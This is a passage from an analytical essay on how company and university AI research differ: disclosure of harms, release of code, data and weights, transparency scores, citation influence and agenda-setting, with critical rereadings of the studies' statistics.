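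The same difficulty affects *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for content analysis. In its first test, models sort short posts about research into five categories. A jury of three language models provides the correct answers, which the researcher who built the benchmark then checks. A high score therefore mostly shows that a model agrees with other models. Double coding by people, as in the study of 100 papers, is slower, but it tests whether people agree with each other, which these checks can't do.

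### Who benefits from efficiency

Birhane and colleagues argue that the most common values in machine learning papers, as the papers define them, favour organisations that are already powerful. Efficiency is their clearest case. 84% of the papers presented efficiency as a merit, but only 15% of those presented needing few resources as one. Many papers gave evidence that efficient methods make it possible to train larger models or use more data, but none gave evidence that they help people with little equipment. Birhane and colleagues compare this to the Jevons paradox in economics, where using a resource more efficiently can increase the total amount consumed.

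The objection is that an efficient method can help poor users even if its inventors never mention them. A model that needs a quarter of the memory may run on a cheap laptop, and a researcher with four GPUs probably gains more from it than a company with a million. NeurIPS's guidance to authors, which *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) reproduces, similarly lists improving the efficiency and accessibility of machine learning among the ways to reduce harm.

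The 15% also depends on how the team sorted its labels. It counted low cost, low memory use and needing less data as efficiency, and treated "requires few resources" as a separate value. A paper that praised its method for using little memory could therefore count as uplifting efficiency without counting towards the 15%, even though using less memory means needing fewer resources. A broader label would probably have given a higher figure.

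Efficient methods may not help everyone else catch up with large companies, which can also adopt them and spend the savings on even bigger models. That may well happen, but showing it would require data on who adopts these methods and what they do with the savings. This part of the study relies on the text of papers, which can show only what their authors said efficiency was for. Its evidence on how often papers promote efficiency is therefore much stronger than its evidence on who benefits.

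### Whether technical papers should discuss harm

Another objection is that there may be good reasons why the 98 papers didn't mention harm. Conference papers are short, and a proof that an algorithm converges may have no foreseeable social effect. Researchers who care about such effects might reasonably discuss them elsewhere. This objection reflects what philosophers call the value-free ideal, the view that social and political values should play little part in scientific work. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, cite the philosopher Heather Douglas, who describes this ideal as influential since the 1960s, and argue that values enter research anyway, for instance when scientists decide what to study.

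NeurIPS tested the objection by accident in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact, good and bad. The statements did not count towards the page limit, and very theoretical papers could state that the requirement was not applicable. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers.

About 90% of the papers made at least some attempt at a statement about the effects of the work. Even among theory papers, where opting out was easiest to justify, the figure was 75%. Most authors could therefore find something to say when they had to, so the earlier silence probably reflected the conventions of the field more than a lack of anything to discuss. But they usually made little effort. The median statement was 138 words long, and most of the 50 researchers in a survey described by Nanayakkara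 and colleagues had spent less than two hours on theirs.

The statements also tended to be positive. Ashurst and colleagues counted an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative" per statement. They call this a crude measure, since an author can describe a benefit to patients without using any such word. Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements closely and found that some authors listed only benefits. One team member coded the statements and the others met regularly to review the coding, which is a weaker check than having two people code the same statements independently.

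Unlike the study of 100 papers, Ashurst and colleagues did compare companies with universities:

| Authors' affiliations | Papers | Opted out of a statement |
|---|---|---|
| Universities only | 1,163 | 11% |
| Companies and universities | 613 | 9% |
| Companies only | 122 | 7% |

Company papers opted out least, but their 7% represents only eight papers, so the difference could easily be due to chance. It could also reflect subject matter. About a quarter of papers on theory and optimisation opted out, compared with 2% of papers on applications, so universities would have a higher rate if they published more theory. The team also found 74 statements ambiguous and counted 45 of them as opt-outs. Counting none of the 74 would have lowered the overall rate from 10% to 7%, and counting all would have raised it to 11%, a range about as wide as the gap between companies and universities.

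The length of the statements also differed little by affiliation. The longest, at 4,337 words, came from OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3. That one statement raised the average for language-processing papers from 223 words to 340, so an average can give a misleading picture of companies' statements. On this evidence, company researchers were about as willing as university researchers to write about social impact. Hagendorff and Meding had similarly found that company and university papers used social-impact terms almost equally often. Neither study measured whether company authors were less frank about harms that could embarrass their employers.

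NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021. In the current version, authors indicate whether their paper discusses both positive and negative impacts, and they may answer no. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026), a paper on statistical testing, answers no and explains that its introduction mentions a benefit but that it doesn't address negative impacts. Authors who discuss harm can now do so anywhere in the paper, which makes it harder to repeat the comparison between companies and universities for later years.

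## How open company and university research is

Two papers can claim the same merits for their methods and still differ in how much of the work outsiders can obtain. Openness has five stages: whether researchers disclose a result at all, write it up, and release the code, the data and the model's weights (its parameters). A project can be open at one stage and closed at another:

| Project | Paper or report | Training code | Training data | Weights |
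|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta, 2024) | Yes | No | No | Yes, with conditions |
| OLMo 3 (the nonprofit Ai2, 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A university model of patient records (invented) | Yes | Yes | No | Perhaps |

Results that a company never discloses can't appear in a table like this.

Outsiders can judge a method from the paper and run it with the code. With the data, they can look for errors or check whether a model saw the test questions during training. With the weights, they can study and adapt a finished model without paying to train it. Many companies instead offer their models through an API (application programming interface), a connection to the company's servers. Outsiders can then test the model's answers but can't inspect its internals, and the company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

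Shared code seems to help a great deal in checking results. Gundersen et al. (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, tried to reproduce published AI studies. They at least partly reproduced 6 of the 7 that shared code and data (86%), but only 5 of the 15 that shared data alone (33%). Code helped even when incomplete or badly documented. With so few papers, though, the true rates could be as low as 49% for the first group and as high as 58% for the second.

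*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* used these two rates to estimate that 64% of experimental papers at five AI conferences in 2024 were reproducible, up from 28% in 2014. The increase in sharing behind this estimate is well supported, but the 64% figure depends on those 22 papers.

### Code and data in conference papers

In 2019, Odd Erik Gundersen compared how well university and company researchers document their work. He surveyed 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general AI conferences. For each of the 325 papers that reported experiments, he recorded which of 16 items it provided, including source code, training data and a description of the hardware.

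University papers scored higher than papers with non-university authors on 15 of the 16 items and tied on the other. Only three of the differences were statistically significant: university papers more often shared training data, described the hardware and stated a hypothesis. Gundersen also combined the items into three overall scores, none of which differed significantly between the two groups. About 9% of university papers shared the code for their method, compared with 5% (three of 57) of the others.

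Only 10 of the 325 papers came from industry alone, and one of those shared its code. Ten papers are far too few to show how open companies are when they work without universities. The other 47 papers outside the university group were collaborations, some with government or private research institutes instead of companies. Microsoft and IBM contributed to about half of these 57 papers, so the results may reflect those two firms more than companies in general.

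Gundersen later worked with Coakley and colleagues on a much larger comparison. They used his 400 papers to refine their instructions to a Google language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They then used the model to check all 56,800 papers from the five conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven items: code, open datasets, pseudocode, hardware, software versions, experimental settings and how the researchers split their data for training and testing. The team checked 160 papers by hand and found that the model detected links to code well, with an F1 score of 93%.

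Over the decade, the proportion of experimental papers that linked to code rose from 13% to 69%, and those with both code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. To compare affiliations, the team checked which group had the higher rate for each item at each conference in each year. Papers with a company author led in 200 of these comparisons and university papers in 177, a difference that could easily be due to chance. University papers led in most comparisons up to 2017, but company papers have led in most since 2018.

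The overall result combines two opposite patterns. From 2022 to 2024, university papers were more likely to link to code in nearly all of the 15 comparisons (five conferences over three years), while company papers were more likely to use open datasets in nearly all of them. But a paper counts as using an open dataset if it relies on a well-known public one, so a company can score well without releasing any data. The code figures, which favour universities, are better evidence of what researchers share.

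The comparison also ignores the size of each lead, so a lead of half a percentage point counts the same as one of 20 points. The team published actual rates only for three early conferences (AAAI 2014, AAAI 2016 and IJCAI 2016), where 10.9% of university papers and 9.9% of company papers linked to code. That gap is much smaller than other studies have found.

Coakley and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the change since 2018. The papers companies still submit may be essentially academic research by people with academic habits, or they may describe work whose code no longer gives the company an edge. In either case, company papers could become more open while companies became more secretive.

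### How large the gap in code release is

Three other studies report code release rates. *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* (2020) studied a neighbouring field and counted compiled programs as well as source code. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023) recorded links to code or data in papers from the 2022 meeting of EMNLP, a leading language-processing conference. Besiroglu and colleagues examined 94 NeurIPS papers that introduced new machine learning models.

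| Study | Released by universities | Released by companies | How it treats companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Code Replicability in Computer Graphics* | 45.4% | 31.3% | Any company involvement |
| *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* | 94.0% | 75.0% | Institutions sorted by type |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 81% | About 49% (estimate) | All authors at companies |

The largest gap is also the least certain. Besiroglu and colleagues used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of releasing code change with the proportion of authors who work for companies. The odds are the probability of release divided by the probability of no release. Going from no company authors to all company authors multiplied the odds by *e*⁻¹·⁵², or about 0.22. University teams released code 81.4% of the time, or at odds of 4.4 to 1. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of slightly less than 1 to 1, or a 49% probability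 of release.

The standard error of that estimate is 0.72, so the 95% confidence interval for the release rate of all-company papers is roughly 19% to 80%. The top of this range is close to the university rate. On average, only 27% of a paper's authors worked for companies, so the sample probably contained few all-company papers.

Differences in subject could explain part of the gap between companies and universities in other studies. In computer graphics, 58% of papers on images released software, compared with 17% of papers on fabrication. If companies worked more on topics where sharing is rare, they would look less open even if they shared as often as universities working on those topics. In AI for healthcare, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) found that industry papers shared code only slightly less often than others, and that most papers of every kind shared none. Papers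 using electronic health records shared the least, possibly because of privacy.

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the 2019 NeurIPS conference, found that company authors often left code out of their first submission and added it by the final version. They may have needed time to get permission. Most company papers reported code in the final version, though university papers still did so more often. A study of early versions would therefore find a larger gap than a study of published papers.

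Estimates of how many papers share code also depend on where researchers look for links. *Paper2Code* (2025) found code links for only 19.5% of papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 because it searched abstracts. Coakley and colleagues searched the full text of papers at those three conferences and two others, and found links in 69%. Neither study checked whether the code worked.

Despite these problems, every study of code release found that papers with company authors were less likely to come with code. The difference is probably real, perhaps 10 to 20 percentage points. It may be larger when no university is involved, but too few of those papers have been studied to say by how much.

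### Released models

Developers of prominent models share much less than researchers who publish conference papers. Stanford HAI reports that 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 came without their training code and only four had open-source training code. For the other 11, the code had restrictive terms or its status was unclear. Developers most often provided access through an API (45 models), and next most often released weights that anyone could use, modify and redistribute.

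Openness has declined rapidly. In 2020, the training code for notable models was open source about as often as it was unreleased. Since then, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing training data size and training time for several of their largest models. Outsiders can still estimate training compute from the hardware, but they have no comparable way to work out what data a company used.

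These figures can't show how companies differ from universities, because universities built only one of the 95 models on their own. Companies' growing share of the list may also explain part of the trend. If companies were always more secretive than universities and then came to build nearly all notable models, the list would become less open even if no company had changed its policy. The same companies no longer publish details that they used to publish, which is better evidence that their policies have changed.

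### What the transparency index measures

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many tasks. A company gets one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately:

- 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data sources, pay for data workers, computing power and energy.
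- 30 concern the model itself, including its weights, abilities, risks and safeguards.
- 36 concern its use, such as the number of users, government contracts and reports of misuse.

The index therefore measures how open a company is about its business as well as its research. A company earns only one point for releasing its model weights. Three influential developers that release weights (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) averaged 30 points, while two others, IBM and AI21 Labs, averaged 81. IBM had the highest score, 95, and xAI and Midjourney had the lowest, 14.

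The average score on the index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The fall may partly reflect changes to the index rather than companies becoming less open. The 2023 and 2024 editions used the same 100 questions, but the 2025 edition changed many of them, added more on how companies acquire data and how people use their models, and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time.

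The team twice changed how it collected information. In 2023, it searched for what companies had already made public. In 2024, companies submitted reports that revealed new information on an average of 16.6 items each, and these disclosures accounted for much of that year's improvement. In 2025, some companies didn't submit reports, so the team gathered the information itself for six of the 13.

Comparing each company's scores across years removes the effect of the new entrants, but not of the new questions. Between 2024 and 2025, Amazon's score fell by two points, Anthropic's by five, Google's by six, OpenAI's by 14, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37. Harder questions could explain the small falls, but they are less likely to explain why Meta lost so much more than Google. Mistral was one of the six companies without its own report in 2025, which may have lowered its score, but Anthropic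 was also one of the six and its score fell by only five points.

Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The index's drop from 58 to 40 is therefore probably partly real, but it doesn't mean that companies disclosed 18 fewer of the same things.

None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to evaluate its model. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, and outsiders can't rule this out without access to the training data.

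### Companies that rarely publish

Some companies hardly appear in the scientific literature. In July 2026, John Ioannidis, who studies scientific research at Stanford University, and his co-authors posted a bioRxiv preprint on AI "unicorns", private companies valued at over $1 billion. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), a China Science Daily article by 许 (2026), describes the results.

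The study covered all 317 AI unicorns that existed between 1998 and 2025. It counted journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, a sign that the company led the work. It found 2,077, a third of them preprints. More than half of the companies had none, and together the companies led about one in 1,000 AI papers published in 2025.

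The top 5% of companies received more than 90% of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40%. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more papers that met the study's criteria.

The one-in-1,000 figure is much lower than other estimates of companies' share of AI papers partly because it covers only unicorns, which excludes large listed companies such as Google, Microsoft and Meta. The study also left out papers on which a company researcher was only a middle author, and its total included AI papers published anywhere, not just at leading conferences. Many unicorns probably sell products that use other companies' models and do little publishable research.

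Ioannidis argues that if a company has no scientific record, outsiders can't tell whether its claims are true and reproducible. He raised a similar concern in 2015 about Theranos, a blood-testing company that had no peer-reviewed research and later turned out to have committed fraud.

Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, objects that many AI companies publish through blog posts and technical reports, which the study didn't count. Start-ups move faster than peer review, which can take months or years. Ghosh thinks the important question is whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

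This is a good reason not to assume that a company without papers discloses nothing, but it doesn't show that blog posts and reports make up for the missing papers. The transparency index counts information wherever a company makes it public, and the 13 developers still averaged 40 points. A company also decides what to include in a blog post, while reviewers can ask for a missing comparison or reject a paper without one.

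Companies have commercial reasons to publish less. Nur Ahmed, who co-wrote the study of deep learning and elite universities, says that patents protect drug companies when they publish, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing an advance. Mohamed Abdalla, who co-wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project*, says that Google patented parts of the Transformer, but nobody pays Google to use it.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had since made its internal review of papers stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The delay would have little effect on a count of papers over ten years. But AI research moves so fast that six months could be most of the period in which a result is useful to a competitor, or to a university researcher choosing a project.

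### Open software and weights

Companies also release some of the field's most important tools for free. Researchers everywhere have used PyTorch, developed by Facebook, and TensorFlow, developed by Google, to build neural networks. A university team that posts its own code online has often built it on one of them. Counting the papers that come with code doesn't measure this contribution, because it gives the same weight to a widely used program and a script nobody runs.

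Companies are still involved in newer tools. *From RL Papers to Framework Code* (2026) examined which published methods were added to seven open-source programs for training models with reinforcement learning. Some of the methods came from the same company that maintained the program, so the study repeated its analysis without them. A company that maintains a popular program can make its own methods easier to use than other people's, even though everyone can read the code.

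Released weights may help universities even more, because few could train comparable models themselves. Companies built nearly all the notable models from 2025, so they probably also built most of those with freely usable weights. If companies published every detail of their methods but kept the weights private, many academics would have less to work with than they do now.

These contributions don't make up for everything that companies withhold. Researchers can't learn from PyTorch how Meta chose the training data for Llama, and they can learn very little about it from Llama's weights. To find out whether a model learned a harmful behavior from particular documents, they need those documents or at least a good description of them. Openness at one stage of development therefore helps some research projects a great deal but doesn't help others.

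Companies also choose which stages to open. Releasing free weights can draw customers away from a competitor's paid model. Releasing training data brings less commercial benefit and carries legal risks. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle Bartz v. Anthropic, amid continuing copyright lawsuits. Companies facing such lawsuits have a good reason not to list their sources, even if they support open science.

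### Withholding for safety

Safety is a better justification than profit for some secrecy. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't take them back, and users can remove safeguards through further training. According to Wan and colleagues, several companies said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks to an acceptable level before releasing a model. Keeping the weights private seems reasonable for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and so does withholding the most dangerous test results.

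The safety argument is harder to assess for training methods. Publishing them could help less careful developers build dangerous models sooner, but it would also help competitors, so a company would have a reason to keep them secret even if it weren't worried about safety. Secrecy also slows only other developers, not the company that keeps the secret. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, says both open and secret research could speed up the development of models that cause serious social and safety problems.

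Safety concerns explain much less of what the index found. Companies were most secretive about their training data, computing power, users and economic effects. Publishing a model's water use or the pay of data workers would be unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly all of these things and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand more information than consumers do.

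A company that withholds information for safety can still show it to a few trusted outsiders. Wan and colleagues found that only some companies let third parties evaluate their models before release, and companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their evaluations. Some of that detail may be dangerous, such as questions about making viruses. But giving qualified evaluators private access would avoid most of that risk, so a company that refuses it needs a more specific reason than safety.

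## Whether other researchers follow the companies

Companies could shape AI research well beyond their own laboratories by changing what university researchers work on. They set the agenda in this sense if researchers outside companies would have studied something else had the companies acted differently. Suppose a university group switched from logic-based systems to language models in 2023. If it would have switched even without ChatGPT, then OpenAI didn't set its agenda by releasing ChatGPT. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so researchers have to look for indirect evidence of influence.

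The test covers both good and bad influence. A company meets it if it wins over half the field by publishing a better method, or if it pays professors to drop an awkward subject.

### How companies could set the agenda

Companies most visibly influence other researchers through published papers, but a citation alone doesn't show that anyone changed direction. Better evidence would be that researchers new to a subject took it up after citing a company paper, and did so more often than after citing an equally good university paper.

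Benchmarks and software may be a less visible way for companies to influence other researchers. Companies hold most of the leading benchmark results and maintain widely used tools, and doctoral students tend to pick projects that existing tools make easy. If the tools influence what researchers study, work on a subject should grow after a company releases a tool for it and shrink after the company abandons that tool.

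The effect of company funding would show up in the later work of people who received it. The cleanest test would compare applicants who narrowly won a company grant with those who narrowly missed one. Hiring prospects can affect people who never receive company money, such as a student who picks a thesis topic in the hope of a job at Google. If so, thesis topics should follow pay and job adverts, especially in departments that send many graduates to companies. This influence is probably the hardest to detect, because these students' papers don't mention a company.

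### Citations to company-funded papers

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues studied funding and citations together, using 49,811 papers in the Scopus database from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. They identified funders from the acknowledgements. The company-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020 and was 9% in 2022. Although the paper's title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor nonprofit as a company. They could not match NeurIPS in Scopus, so they used ICML in its place. This is a serious gap because NeurIPS is the largest machine learning conference and companies are prominent there.

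| Funding named in the paper | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | "High citation impact" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 12% |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4% |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | 2% |

The percentages in the last column use a different citation threshold for each group, so the sixfold gap between company-funded and unfunded papers is not a like-for-like comparison. Each percentage matches the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count, an unfunded one 380, and one with public or nonprofit funding 893.

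This ratio also falls as a group grows, even if the added papers are cited just as often. Four papers with 4, 3, 2 and 1 citations have an h-index of 2, or 50% of the number of papers. Four more papers with the same citations raise the h-index only to 3, or 37.5%. The unfunded group was four times the size of the company-funded one, so part of the gap comes from size alone. Company-funded papers are still well ahead on the medians, which are a fairer comparison. The exact values call for some caution, because the means imply 6.7 million citations in total, while Gnewuch and colleagues report 2.3 million for these papers.

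Funding type explains little of the difference in citations between individual papers. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance, but the correct figure is the square of the correlation, about 1.8%.

They also introduce the Citation Preference Ratio, which compares the citations a group of papers receives with its share of all papers:

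CPR(f) = C(f) / E(f), where E(f) = C × N(f) / N

Here *C(f)* is the number of citations to papers with funding type *f*, and *E(f)* is the number expected if people cited all types at the same rate. *C* is the total number of citations, *N(f)* the number of papers of that type and *N* the total number of papers. If companies funded 10% of papers and there were 1,000 citations, the expected number for company-funded papers would be 100. If they got 150, their ratio would be 1.5.

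The ratio for company-funded papers rose from 2019 onward and passed 1 in 2021, while the ratio for unfunded papers fell. But unfunded papers had the higher ratio until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with their median of 10 citations. One possible explanation is that the ratio includes older papers from outside the ten conferences, which have had longer to collect citations and may be less likely to name a funder.

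A ratio above 1 can have several causes. Gnewuch and colleagues mention tools such as PyTorch, whose users cite the paper that introduced it. Companies may also fund researchers who were already successful.

Their figures on who cites company-funded work are more useful for detecting influence. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of references that went to company-funded papers grew by 44% in papers with public or nonprofit funding, 41% in company-funded papers and 39% in unfunded ones. The share grew at about the same pace in all three groups, partly because there were more company-funded papers to cite. If company money had influenced its recipients, their references should have shifted more than other researchers' did.

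### Insularity and recent references

Gnewuch and colleagues conclude that company-funded research is insular, meaning that it mostly draws on other company-funded research. They found that the share of its references that went to company-funded papers was 2 percentage points higher than the average share across all three funding types. Since that average includes company-funded papers, the gap from the average for the other two types is about 3 points.

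That preference is modest, and the other two types favoured their own kind more strongly. Larger groups have more room for a gap in percentage points, so the comparison doesn't prove that the other two types were more insular. But it gives little support to the "greater insularity" in the paper's title.

Company-funded papers also cited slightly newer work. Their references were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for papers with public or nonprofit funding and just over 5 for unfunded papers. The gap between company-funded and unfunded papers is only about three months, and could easily arise if companies fund more work on young subjects, which have little old literature to cite.

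Company-funded papers, papers with other funding and unfunded papers cited much the same fields. The ten fields each group cited most received 77%, 75% and 72% of its references, respectively. Gnewuch and colleagues take this similarity, together with the growing citation of company-funded work, as a sign of Big Tech influence. But the fields would be just as similar if researchers had independently found the same subjects promising.

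### Tracing phrases from paper to paper

*Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) examines which ideas authors take from the papers they cite. The researchers traced noun phrases from abstracts through 166,455 AI papers published up to 2020, treating each phrase as a possible "meme", Richard Dawkins's term for a unit of culture that spreads by copying. They counted 17 companies as Big Tech, including Google, Tencent, Siemens and Samsung.

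To separate ideas from ordinary words, they gave each phrase a meme score:

meme score = frequency × sticking factor / sparking factor

The sticking factor is the share of papers that contain the phrase, among those that cite at least one paper containing it. The sparking factor is the same share among papers that cite no paper containing it. A technical term such as "random forest" should score well because authors mostly use it when they cite others who do. The filter was imperfect, and the 251 top-scoring phrases included "paper" and "results".

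They then calculated a separate sticking factor for each type of institution. For example, if 200 papers cite a Big Tech paper that mentions "transfer learning" and 60 of them use the phrase, the Big Tech factor is 0.3. If 1,000 papers cite a university paper that mentions it and 200 of them use the phrase, the university factor is 0.2.

Across all phrases, Giziński and colleagues found no significant difference between Big Tech, companies in general and academic institutions. But when they compared the same phrases across groups, Big Tech had the highest factors, followed by companies in general and then academic institutions. Both results can hold because academic papers contain many phrases that company papers don't, including medical terms that specialists keep repeating. Comparing the same phrases removes this difference in subject matter, so it is the better test. The statistical test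 they used shows which group tends to be higher, but not by how much.

The Big Tech advantage could still be an artefact of small numbers. In the overall comparison, Giziński and colleagues left out factors of zero. If they also did this when comparing the same phrases, it would have favoured small groups. When only two papers cite Big Tech work containing a phrase, the factor must be 0, 0.5 or 1, so without the zeros it is at least 0.5. When a thousand papers cite academic work containing the phrase, the factor can be as low as 0.001. Papers by Big Tech alone made up about 0.5% of the dataset and ranked first, while academic papers made up almost 98% and ranked last, as this artefact would predict.

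Even a real advantage would not show that other researchers followed the companies. The method doesn't identify where a phrase began, so a Google paper may get credit for spreading a university's idea. Someone who had already been working on transfer learning for years will also use the phrase and cite a well-known Google paper about it. Giziński and colleagues conclude that it is too simple to say Big Tech dominates AI research, which is reasonable, though their data end before ChatGPT's release.

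### Following the method instead of the company

University researchers may study the same things as companies because the methods work. If so, they would have moved to language models no matter who invented them. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence on how a field converges after a breakthrough. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025, but did not compare companies with universities.

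They took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and measured how unevenly the field used them with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all keywords are equally common and approaches 1 if a few dominate. The coefficient stayed flat for decades, including after AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep-learning boom in 2012. It then rose from 0.26 in 2017, the year Google researchers published the Transformer, to 0.33 in 2025. Authors who use language models to write abstracts may have added to the recent rise by making the wording more alike, but that can't explain why the rise began in 2017.

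AlexNet came from the University of Toronto and the Transformer from Google, and research narrowed only after the Transformer. This is some evidence against the idea that researchers simply follow what works. Company influence could explain the difference, but the Transformer may also have replaced a wider range of methods, since people now use it for text, images and proteins. Two cases are too few to tell which explanation is right.

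Lu and colleagues also tracked 3.7 million authors as they moved between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 moves, 54% ended in AI, which is unsurprising given that there were only three groups and AI grew to more than half of all papers. It is more telling that AI gained more researchers than it lost in every year studied, so the movement began long before companies became so prominent in the field.

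Lu and colleagues found that researchers were most likely to switch to AI 31.8 years after their first publication, though they call this group mid-career. If hiring prospects drove the moves, younger researchers should have been the most likely to switch, since they have the most reason to want a company job. But the analysis misses students who chose AI from the start, and hiring prospects probably matter most to them.

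Lu and colleagues checked whether company interests could explain their results by looking at structural biology. Cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging proteins, came out of academic work on instruments. New ideas in the field rose and then fell as it matured, much as they had in computer science after AlexNet and the Transformer. Lu and colleagues conclude that the pattern doesn't depend on a company having sponsored the breakthrough. One of them, James Evans, is affiliated with Google.

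The check is helpful, but it covers only the rise and fall of new ideas, which Lu and colleagues measured by counting nouns that had recently entered abstracts. It doesn't cover the concentration of attention or the movement of researchers, which are closer to agenda-setting. A university breakthrough can start a cycle of new ideas, but companies could still have strengthened the cycle in AI.

The two explanations make different predictions:

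| Event | If companies set the agenda | If researchers follow what works |
|---|---|---|
| A company promotes a method that performs badly | Outsiders take it up anyway | Outsiders soon ignore it |
| A university makes the breakthrough | Fewer outsiders switch than after a similar company result | Just as many switch |
| A company stops funding a subject that still produces results | Outsiders leave it | Outsiders stay |
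| Company money reaches only some researchers | Those researchers switch most | Everyone who can use the method switches |

The evidence from structural biology is relevant to the second prediction, and the similar growth in references to company-funded work is relevant to the fourth. Both give only weak support to the idea that researchers follow what works. None of these three studies tested the other two predictions. Failed company projects would be especially informative, because outsiders who followed a company into a method that didn't work can't have been following the results.

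Companies also influence which methods work. They pay for the chips, software and engineering that let some ideas succeed at a large scale, and an idea without that investment may look worse than it is. University researchers could therefore follow the evidence sensibly and still end up working on the methods that companies had funded.

### What mathematicians say about company goals

Some researchers have complained directly about goals that companies set. On September 11, 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, the same week (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). The medallists object to AI companies using unsolved problems as a benchmark, and call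 solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

The declaration is expert testimony, some of it from people who had been friendly to the companies. Terence Tao, one of the signatories, had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. But the declaration doesn't measure how many mathematicians changed what they study, or what they would have studied otherwise.

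The signatories also selected themselves. The medallists wrote the letter within a week and without wide consultation. More than 7,000 people had signed it within another week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), but nobody knows how many read it and disagreed. One Fields medallist, Gowers, explained his refusal in a blog post, *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026).

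In the Navier–Stokes case, some of the influence ran from mathematicians to OpenAI. Gans (2026) points out in *The Mathematicians are struggling* that mathematicians had put the problem on a list of those that deserved more attention, with a $1 million prize. OpenAI pursued a goal that mathematicians had set, even if they disliked how it did so.

Tao makes a more specific claim in a passage quoted by Willison (2026). He warns that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can set off a large AI effort to solve it first, which gives mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising directions. Researchers could test this by counting the open problems and unfinished projects that mathematicians make public each month, and comparing areas that AI companies have targeted with areas they have left alone. If sharing fell only in the targeted areas, that would be evidence that companies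 had changed how mathematicians work.

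## Why a difference between company and university research is not yet an effect

Company papers come with code less often than university papers, cover fewer topics and collect more citations. But these comparisons are between papers by different people. Measuring the effect of working at a company would mean comparing what a researcher did at Google, for example, with what she would have done if she had stayed at a university. Nobody can observe both, so every study has to use other people's work as a substitute for the one it can't observe.

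### Potential outcomes

Statisticians call the two versions potential outcomes. *The Experimental Ideal*, a chapter of an econometrics textbook, explains them with a survey in which Americans rated their health from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor). People who had spent a night in hospital during the past year averaged 2.79, and everyone else averaged 2.07. The people who went to hospital were probably sicker to begin with, so the difference doesn't show that hospitals make people sicker, and the treatment may well have helped them.

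The same reasoning applies to papers. Let *Y* be 1 if a paper comes with code and 0 if it doesn't. Every paper has two potential outcomes: *Y*(1) if its authors work for a company, and *Y*(0) if the same authors work for a university. Company papers reveal only *Y*(1), and university papers reveal only *Y*(0). Writing E for an average, the observed gap is

E[*Y*(1) | company] − E[*Y*(0) | university]

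Now subtract E[*Y*(0) | company] and add it back. This is the share of company papers that would have come with code if their authors had worked at universities. The total stays the same, but it splits into two parts:

Effect on company papers = E[*Y*(1) | company] − E[*Y*(0) | company]

Selection effect = E[*Y*(0) | company] − E[*Y*(0) | university]

The observed gap always equals the effect on company papers plus the selection effect, which is how much the two groups would have differed even if everyone had worked at a university. But both parts contain E[*Y*(0) | company], which nobody can observe. If AI researchers were randomly assigned to companies and universities, the selection effect would be zero on average, but they aren't.

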